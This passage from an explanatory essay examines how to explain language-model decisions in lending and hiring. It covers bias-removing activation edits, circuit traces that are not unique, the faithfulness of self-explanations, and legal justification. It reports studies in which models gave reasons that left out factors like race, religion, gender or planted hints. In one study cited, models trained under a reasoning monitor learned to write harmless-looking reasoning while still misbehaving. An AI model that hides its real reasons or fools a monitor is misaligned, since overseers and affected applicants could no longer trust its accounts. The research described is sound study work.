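Editing the four open models usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. After the edit, one version of Gemma 3 dropped from 73.2 to 69.5 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while Mistral Small lost only 0.1 points. The edit also changed average acceptance rates by up to 1.8 points in settings without bias.

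The edit also reduced bias when the résumés had no names and the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni group. The models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit may therefore help with proxies, because a company would not have to know in advance which detail reveals a candidate's race. College names also suggest prestige and region, but these would not explain why an edit built from explicit racial signals closed much of the gap.

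The same technique could in principle help explain an individual decision. A company could rerun one application with the edit switched on, and if the answer changed, race or gender may have influenced the original decision. This would be particularly useful when the model's written reasoning mentions neither, as happened on 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or gender. A changed answer would not prove that either factor mattered, because the edit sometimes alters decisions for other reasons. The company would also need access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

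### A mortgage model that treats applicants equally

Lending provides a sharper test of whether fair decisions can hide bias inside a model. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. Google's open model Gemma 3 approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.27 percent of those with white names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one, and the model's confidence was equal for both groups.

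The average difference in activations between the two groups grew from layer to layer and almost vanished in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 applications with white names that the model had approved. When they did this in the middle layers, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, which suggests that the signal reflects race and not just a change of name. Subtracting the difference from the activations for refused applications with Black names had little effect.

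This doesn't show that race influenced any of the original decisions. An injection that large puts the model in a state that real applications may never produce, and the model's ordinary answers were even across races. The behavioural result would be more informative than the injection for a refused applicant who wanted to know whether her name had counted against her.

In a further, more worrying experiment, Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names only. The most effective instruction told the mortgage model to consider how socially credible an applicant seemed, including by name and region, without mentioning race. The model then approved 37.6 percent of new applications with white names and 10 percent of those with Black names. The weakest of the four searches produced a gap of less than 2 percentage points.

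The mortgage model therefore resembles the lender with the hidden point, whose decisions looked fair until someone changed the threshold. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should examine a model's internals as well as its outputs. This seems right for judging how fragile a model's fairness is. But a bank that repeated the behavioural test whenever the instructions changed would have caught the gap without examining the internals.

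Other recent work suggests that editing one direction may not always remove a trait's influence. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tried a similar edit on language models that recommend products or content. The edit reduced the models' internal representation of gender as intended, but that representation was not the only cause of the differences in their recommendations.

### Turning features into factors

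An adverse action notice has to name something the applicant recognises, such as her payment history. But a trace consists of features, which researchers label by interpreting what activates them. Even after pruning, its graph often contains hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

The model may have no feature that matches the factor in question. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". They found no feature that was active in all twelve, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word appears. If "low income" were spread across features in the same way, someone would have to decide which features to count before the lender could say how much income mattered.

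Tripathy and Buckmann had similar difficulty with race. They searched four layers of Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders, another tool for splitting activations into features, and found no feature that clearly represented race. They think the information may be spread over many features, or that the autoencoders had too few features to capture it. Yet the injection had shown that the information was there and could change decisions.

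In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found neurons associated with race and ethnicity in three open models, but the neurons overlapped with geography, language and culture. In one model, a neuron associated with Asian identity corresponded to Chinese surnames, and one associated with Black identity corresponded to Jamaica, the Caribbean and jazz. The researchers reversed the effect of selected neurons, which changed some biased predictions but left substantial effects in place. If neurons like these contributed to a refusal, it would be unclear whether the letter should give race, national origin or language as the reason.

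### More than one correct trace

A trace would be a poor basis for a letter if another researcher could trace the same decision and reach a different account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this can happen, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network learned XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

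Méloux and colleagues studied a small network with two inner layers of three neurons each. They found 85 different circuits within it that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and on average each circuit had more than 500 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. They also started with two candidate procedures and looked for them in the network. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons. When they repeated the work on other small networks, none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

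These are toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Language models learn many things, so the problem could be milder for them. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who believes it disappears in larger models should have to show why.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the problem in three small language models. The answer to one question was "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, but the model first had to identify the main character, Simba. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question about the main character into this one, the models preferred "Simba". This method changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons in each case. In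 17 of the 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can mislead. Switching off 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. The 12 neurons seem to have supplied something that every question needed rather than stored the relevant fact, because replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference. Likewise, if switching off certain neurons turns a refusal into an approval, those neurons may have nothing to do with the applicant.

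Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour alone. They write that strict versions of both are hard to achieve because models often have several pathways that do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, adapted here to lending. Suppose components A and B both register a missed payment, and the model refuses if either is active. If B is removed, A still produces every correct decision, and vice versa. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

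Changing one component at a time helps in this example. If a researcher activates B for an applicant with no missed payment, the model refuses her. An account that includes only A predicts approval, so only the account with both components is correct. Real models have far too many components to test exhaustively this way. Finding the smallest circuit is also computationally intractable, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the circuits researchers extract are highly unstable and change with nearly every source of variation it examined.

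If one trace runs through A and another through B, both lead back to the applicant's missed payment, so the notice would be the same. The lack of a unique trace becomes serious for her when one trace leads to her payment history and another to her postcode. The lender could then test the two accounts by changing each fact in the application and running the model again.

### Modest uses, tested on a task

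Some researchers don't think an explanation of a model has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict the model, control it or make better decisions. They illustrate this view with a dispute over a method for finding and changing concepts inside models. Critics warned that such interventions can activate dormant pathways and so produce an explanation that misrepresents what the model normally does. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that they could still use it to predict and change the model's behaviour.

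The same criticism applies to the injection of a racial signal into the mortgage model. It may give a wrong picture of how the model normally decides, but it was useful for finding out whether the model could become biased, and the experiment with altered instructions supported the result.

The hiring study fits the pragmatic position well. Karvonen and Marks measured the gaps before and after the edit and checked whether it harmed the model's performance. They did not have to describe the whole computation behind an interview decision, or show that their direction represented only race. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) similarly tests a range of edit strengths, measuring both the remaining effect of the sensitive trait and the model's accuracy, because stronger edits can make predictions worse.

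The most defensible use of a trace in explaining a refusal is probably to suggest what to test. If a graph indicates that the model relied on the applicant's postcode, the lender can change the postcode and rerun the application. If the decision changes, the lender can cite the postcode in its letter, and that reason would hold even if the graph were incomplete. This helps with the main weakness of probing, that someone must suspect a factor before testing it. It does not help with a factor like the hidden point, which contributes to the score but never changes the decision under the current rules. For that, an auditor would have to rely on the internal evidence.

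### Traces as legal evidence

None of the laws described earlier requires a lender to trace a model's internal computation. The Court of Justice came closest in CK's case when it required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", but it accepted an account that the person can understand and use. Tripathy and Buckmann describe output audits as the current standard. In hiring, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated employment decision tools. It is unclear whether any court or regulator has accepted a trace as evidence about an individual decision.

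A court that wanted to use a trace would face practical obstacles. CK could have recalculated her score from the expert's list, but checking a trace would require the model, the saved application and the substitute network, which is expensive to train. The court could examine these in private to protect trade secrets, as it can with a scoring formula. But grouping and labelling features involves judgment, so an expert for the applicant and an expert for the bank could start from the same graph and disagree about which factors it shows.

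## The view that a language model can report its own reasons

A lender that uses a language model to decide on loans can ask the model why it refused an applicant. The answer, called a self-explanation, is in plain language, so nobody has to label features or fit a simpler model, and it takes almost no work to produce. If a loan officer finds it vague, she can ask a follow-up question, which she can't do with a list of Shapley values.

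A more ambitious argument for self-explanations is that a model may have information about itself that nobody could learn from its behaviour. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. If a language model had similar access to its own computation, its account of a refusal might include a factor that testers had never thought to vary. But a model can be wrong about its own method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was when it said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.

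### Reasoning before an answer and explanation after it

A language model writes one token at a time and takes everything it has written so far into account when it chooses the next. If it writes "this applicant missed a payment and earns little" and then "refuse", that reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, can influence the decision. If the model writes "refuse" first and the loan officer then asks why, its explanation can't have influenced the decision, because the model writes it afterwards from the application, the decision and her question.

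The reasoning a model writes before an answer may not be what produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require four things of a faithful chain of thought: each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, the text includes every critical cause, and the steps are sound. Researchers can test the first two by deleting or altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. In one example, a model working out the square root of 144 still answered 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". Models also sometimes write down a wrong intermediate result and then continue with the right one, without mentioning the correction. In these cases, some of the work must have happened outside the text. Deletion tests are imperfect, though, because a model may react unpredictably to edited reasoning it would never have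 written itself.

Written reasoning is most likely to affect the answer when the model can't solve the task without it. A decision on a short loan application probably doesn't require it, so the answer may be fixed before the model writes any reasons. Even on harder tasks, some of the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than from what the reasoning says. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless filler, such as a row of dots.

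*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. A lender that asked for reasons before only some decisions might therefore treat similar applicants differently.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

An accurate account of how a model decides should help people predict its decisions in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Their procedure had four steps:

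1. Give the model a case, such as a description of a patient, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in no more than two features.
3. Ask five predictor models how the first model will answer the similar case, once without showing them the explanation and once with it.
4. Compare the predictions with the answer that the model actually gives.

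The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The questions included whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would leave a company and whom a self-driving car should spare. Every question had two possible answers. The measure, which they call normalized simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

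The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that predictors achieve with the explanation. If they are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33 percent. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made predictions worse.

Suppose an observer knows only that the toy lender refused an applicant with both problems and guesses that it refuses everyone who has missed a payment. She is right about two of the other three possible applicants. The explanation "we refused you because of your missed payment" leaves her guesses unchanged, so its gain is 0. The explanation "we refused you because you had both problems" corrects her one mistake, so its gain is 1.

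Self-explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent, corresponding to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among commercial models. The subject mattered more, with an average gain of 43 percent on diabetes and 6 percent on moral dilemmas.

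Part of the shortfall comes from randomness, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest gain any explanation could have achieved was 78 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Both models achieved about 35 percent, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

A predictor may also ignore the explanation and rely on its own knowledge of heart disease or salaries. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises this problem about using language models as predictors. Mayne and colleagues reduce it by subtracting the accuracy that the predictors achieve without the explanation.

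### Whether the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation could help with prediction even if it drew on no self-knowledge. A competent stranger who reads an application and learns that the lender refused it can often guess why. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The table shows the average gain for the three best models in each family.

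| Model family | Gain with self-explanations | Gain with another model's explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better than an outside model's explanations in every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. Some of the advantage may come from a model reading its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models wrote none and still had a small advantage.

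The table also shows that outside models' explanations achieved roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from something another model could supply when given only the case and the answer. The rest need not come from introspection either, because a model explaining its own answer may work through the case again with the same tendencies, while a model from another family has different ones.

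In a stricter comparison, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026, *Would this change your answer?*) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, using separate data for each task. A model with privileged access to its own reasons should have predicted itself better than the other model could after the same training, but neither did. The result may not hold for much larger models, but it suggests that a well-informed outsider can sometimes predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself can.

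Other experiments give mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' stated judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models that have learned a decision rule from examples can sometimes put it into words, and training can improve this ability.

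Apparent self-knowledge can also be ordinary inference. *In-Context Neurofeedback* discusses a model that correctly reported its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, but another model that read the same text could work out the temperature equally well. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but not universal or reliable. Privileged access can't help when a language model explains a decision made by a separate set of rules.

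### Principles that the model did not follow

Some explanations make predictions worse. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, all five predictors gave the wrong answer for 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model. The rate was about 15 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model and between 6 and 9 percent for leading models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. At a rate of 7 percent, a lender that sent 10,000 refusal letters would seriously mislead about 700 people.

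One of these explanations came from a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. This explanation implies that it would make the same choice whoever was on the road. But when the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing straight would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

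The stated principle didn't mention gender, although only gender had changed between versions of the question. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Each model answered each version only once, so the reversals could be partly due to chance. The example still shows why a respectable general principle is weak evidence about a decision until someone tests it on a case where applying it would be inconvenient. A lender's model might write that it "gives priority to stable finances" but apply that standard more strictly to some applicants than to others.

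### Planting a hint and looking for it in the explanation

Researchers can also test explanations by adding something to the input that they know will influence the model and checking whether the model mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used multiple-choice prompts in which the correct answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on later questions even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued in detail for the wrong answers.

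Those models lacked the training in long written reasoning that later ones received. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of the later models by putting a suggested answer in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, the models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Chua and Evans found that R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training, did so 7 percent of the time. The training seems to make models more likely to mention hints, but the rate also depends on which hints researchers use.

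*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model was given. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests based on hints can overstate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. An omission matters to a refused loan applicant if she could have corrected the missing factor or if the lender had no right to use it.

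Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests will become uninformative as models stop falling for hints. A newer experiment suggests that this hasn't happened yet. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They gave the models information about the user's political or ethical preferences, either as a direct summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the models had to infer those preferences. The information came in the user's message or through a document-retrieval tool.

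The researchers measured how often an answer followed the preference while the reasoning did not record a decision to adapt to it:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40 percent of those record the decision, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent of all answers. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when it came through a tool. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Some answers might have matched the preference by chance, so these comparisons are more informative than the absolute rates.

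The finding matters for lending because a model that evaluates applications may retrieve bank statements and emails in the same way. Regular donations to a mosque would suggest an applicant's religion without stating it. The study tested users' preferences, not protected traits, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that such influences are among the least likely to appear in the model's written reasoning. It is also unclear how far the results apply to the newest closed models.

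### Comparing what a model cites with what moves its answer

Hints are artificial, so other researchers vary facts that a real decision might involve. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, character and age, but never gender.

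Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score by calculating two numbers for each concept in a question, such as the candidates' gender or age. The first is the concept's effect on the answers, measured by how far the distribution of answers shifts when they change the concept. The second is how often the explanations cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers. A model scores close to 1 if it often cites the concepts with large effects and rarely cites the others.

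The researchers used another language model to rewrite the questions and collected 50 responses to each version.

| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score rests on only 30 questions, so the margins of error are too wide to rank the models with confidence. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o answered that it could not tell because the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the description was no less ambiguous, but the model often chose the man who had asked for help. So the references to wealth had contributed to its caution, perhaps because of safety training, but its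 explanations never cited them.

A model's explanations can omit influential factors even when the subject isn't sensitive. In a medical question about a teenager who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other concept, yet its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

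### Factors missing from the reasons for loan decisions

In these experiments, the researchers chose questions likely to reveal a problem. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unmentioned factors in decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. A language model read 30 sample inputs for each task and suggested factors that might matter. The program then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed or reversed it, and asked the model under test to decide on both.

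The researchers counted a factor as an unmentioned bias if it met two conditions. It had to change decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other. The model also had to cite it in no more than 30 percent of the responses where the decision changed. They use "bias" for any systematic influence, whether or not it is unfair. In 2,500 artificial loan applications, they found these among seven models:

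| Change to the application | Models affected | Increase in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male applicant | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| More proficient English | Both Gemma 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal tone | Both Gemma 3 models | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority instead of majority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
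| Minority instead of majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other and wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Either response would look reasonable to a loan officer who read it alone, so seeing the problem requires comparing the two.

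The model answered each version only once, so this pair does not prove that religion decided the case. The evidence that religion affected decisions comes from all 2,500 applications, where many more decisions changed in one direction than in the other. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of its responses.

One weakness of the search is that the program that rewrites an application may change more than it should. The researchers discarded 42 percent of the suggested factors for this reason and warn that some flawed ones may remain. They also tested the method on a model that they had instructed to favour certain factors. The search found 85 percent of the biases that the model was told to conceal, and it correctly excluded every bias that the model stated openly.

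Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unmentioned biases than most of the other models, partly because it often discusses demographic details. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to underwriting, which the study counts as a mention. But the claim of irrelevance can be false, so a model that mentions more traits does not necessarily give a more accurate account of its decisions.

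Models are also unreliable when people ask them how a factor affects their predictions in general. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small open models whether each factor would have a positive, neutral or negative effect on predictions such as loan repayment, and compared the answers with Shapley values. Average agreement ranged from 25 to 57 percent, depending on the model and the wording, while guessing would give 33 percent. The researchers suspect the models judged factors by their names, so that anything with "profit" in it sounded favourable. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, report similar mismatches on Lending Club loans. These models were much weaker than current ones, and Shapley values depend on their own assumptions, so the result is a reason for caution more than a measure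 of how accurate self-explanations are today.

### Why the results differ

A self-explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the factor that matters most legally. Suppose an applicant's religion, which US law bars lenders from considering, reverses 4 percent of a lender's decisions. An explanation that correctly describes the effects of income and debt but never mentions religion could lead to the right prediction in the other 96 percent, and so have a high simulatability gain.

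The lender that secretly adds a point for race is an extreme case. When the lender's threshold is 4, the explanation "you had both problems" predicts every decision, so the explanation's gain is 1, but it does not reveal the extra point.

The choice of factors also affects the results. Mayne and colleagues compared real cases that differed in ordinary ways, such as age or hours of work. Hint and bias tests focus on influences that a model might leave out of its explanation, because its training discourages it from discussing them or because they would poorly justify its answer. Mayne and colleagues also checked whether explanations were more misleading when a protected trait changed. In income predictions, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex and age did not. This is some evidence that the models were not covering up social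 bias. But the result would be the same if those traits rarely changed the answer, and a shift of 2 or 3 percentage points would be hard to detect this way.

Their study also gave models no obvious reason to misreport. They leave open whether the results would hold for a model that had one.

### Getting models to disclose more

A lender could instruct its model to report everything that influenced a decision. Gema and colleagues tested an instruction to attribute relevant information to its source, but it narrowed the gap in openness between user messages and tools in only seven of the 15 models. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because they became less open about preferences in user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

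Training has produced larger improvements, though they may not carry over to new situations. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions. They tried to get broader results by training on a wider range of behaviour. Their program looked for unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

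Models trained on thousands of such experiments became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour, including in types of conversation not in the training data. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcript. Training them to write open-ended explanations was less successful. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the effects they confidently described were often wrong. The study also gave predictors three tools for reading a model's activations, but none improved the predictions.

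Some training could make explanations worse. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor penalised models for suspicious reasoning during training. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Similarly, a lender that penalised its model for mentioning race might get a model that still takes race into account but no longer mentions it.

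### From a self-explanation to a letter

If a US lender copied its model's explanation into an adverse action notice, the notice might not describe the factors "actually considered". As with a trace, it is safer to use the explanation to decide what to test. If the explanation lists the applicant's short employment history, the lender can change that entry and rerun the application before including the reason in the notice.

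The wording of the request matters too. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites research by Hong and Roth in which models' written reasoning helped predictors considerably more than the importance scores the models assigned to each factor. A lender that needs a ranked list of factors should therefore be wary of asking the model for one directly.

Letters that tell people what would have changed the result need even more care. The 2025 study *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested whether models could state the smallest change that would reverse their answers. As Arcuschin and colleagues summarise it, the models proposed changes that were either far larger than necessary or too small to make a difference. An applicant who received a letter based on such an answer might try to raise her income by £20,000 when £5,000 would have been enough, or raise it by the stated amount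 and be refused again. The lender can avoid both mistakes by running the model with several incomes before it sends the letter.

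## The view that justification, testing and appeal matter more than explanation

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know whether the lender was entitled to refuse her, or whether it treats people like her worse than others. A refusal letter can name the right factors and income threshold without answering either question. Some critics of explainability requirements think these questions matter more than how a model reached its output, and that people have better ways of answering them.

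### Reasons that hold up in law

Górski distinguishes explaining a decision (the context of "discovery") from justifying it (the context of "justification"). A judge's intuitions may have influenced her ruling, but the parties receive a judgment with reasons they can dispute. In his view, tools such as SHAP describe only discovery. A justification would set out the facts of the case and the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument that the applicant and a supervisory authority can follow.

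Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a court that calls an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they aren't bound by it and can't justify a ruling by saying only that an expert decided the matter. He thinks a bank should likewise have to give its own reasons.

Requiring lenders to justify their decisions could expose a wrong that a faithful explanation would only report. The EU's consumer credit directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, limited to what is necessary and proportionate for the loan. If a lender refused someone partly because of where she shops, a faithful explanation would mention her shopping. To justify the refusal, the lender would also have to argue that the directive allows it to consider her shopping, which could be difficult.

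Górski also reports that lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and similar tools, such as text with highlighted fragments, were unsure how to interpret it. This is evidence against sending people raw technical output. It is weaker evidence against a plain sentence such as "we would have approved you at £45,000", which needs no training to understand. Górski's conclusion is milder than his title, because he reads the right to explanation as covering both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

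### Errors that show only in aggregate

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale feared that the search for a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy". They developed the argument in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) by comparing a right to explanation with online consent. People agree to privacy policies they haven't read, which protects the company more than the user. Similarly, few people would bother to demand an explanation, and a company could point to the right as proof that it was accountable.

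A person who obtains an explanation may still be unable to see what is wrong. Edwards and Veale note that most bias is inadvertent and may be visible only when someone looks at all of a system's users together. They would therefore shift more of the work from individuals to organisations. The GDPR already requires companies to assess the impact of high-risk processing before they begin. It also lets people authorise an outside body to complain for them, and lets member states allow such bodies to act without a request from anyone affected. Edwards and Veale are more doubtful about certification, because bodies that depend on their members' fees have little reason to punish those members.

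*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises a related argument about medicine that London made in 2019. Doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, so London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. If hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed. In a 2021 article, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope". Krishnan, whom Buijsman also discusses, extends the argument to discrimination, which she thinks people can detect from the distribution of a system's outcomes without understanding the system.

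Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two alternatives, statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees.

| Tool | Where it works well | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantee | Problems that people can specify completely, such as encryption or a fair lottery | Most real problems don't meet this condition |
| Statistical evidence | Measurable outcomes, where fault doesn't matter and society can wait for some harm to occur | It cannot assign blame for a particular decision |
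| Explanation | Unclear objectives and inputs that may contain errors | It costs money and may require a less accurate system |

Lending has features of both the second and third rows. Anyone with the records can measure approval rates and defaults, but those averages won't reveal a mistake in an individual file. In areas such as employment and housing, US discrimination law can require a decision-maker to explain itself once statistical evidence shows that its process disproportionately excludes a race or gender.

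### A duty designed for human deciders

*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) concludes that the law requires decision-makers to give reasons mainly to influence how they decide. An official who knows that she will have to defend a decision takes more care over it, and her stated reasons commit her in later cases. The treatment of juries supports this reading. Juries mostly don't have to give reasons, and the paper suggests that the law allows this because having to deliberate until they agree restrains jurors in another way.

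Planning to explain a model's output with SHAP doesn't make the output better. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also doubt that an automatically generated explanation shows respect for the person who receives it, or that most people could use one to defend their rights. But they think explanations are very good at making a system seem trustworthy. They cite a review of several hundred papers, ending in 2017, which found that research on using explanations to increase trust or persuade users grew sharply while research on transparency levelled off.

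The argument about care overlooks the people who choose the model. A bank that would have to write "we refused you because of where you shop" might decide not to give its model that information. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that a duty to explain could influence developers and companies this way, but they want evidence that it does. A legal duty can also be useful in ways beyond its original purpose. A letter showing that the lender recorded the wrong income helps the applicant, even if having to write it made no one more careful.

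### Choosing the explanation that suits the company

A company that explains its own decision may have a reason to give a less informative explanation than it could. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, such as engineers debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a refused applicant who suspects discrimination. Engineers want the most informative explanation, while a bank facing a complaint wants one that the applicant can't use against it. The bank can do this without lying, because it can choose among several defensible explanations.

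The toy lender, for instance, could mention only the missed payment if the applicant might challenge how it defines "low income".

Bordt and colleagues show that with real models the company can influence the explanation in several ways:

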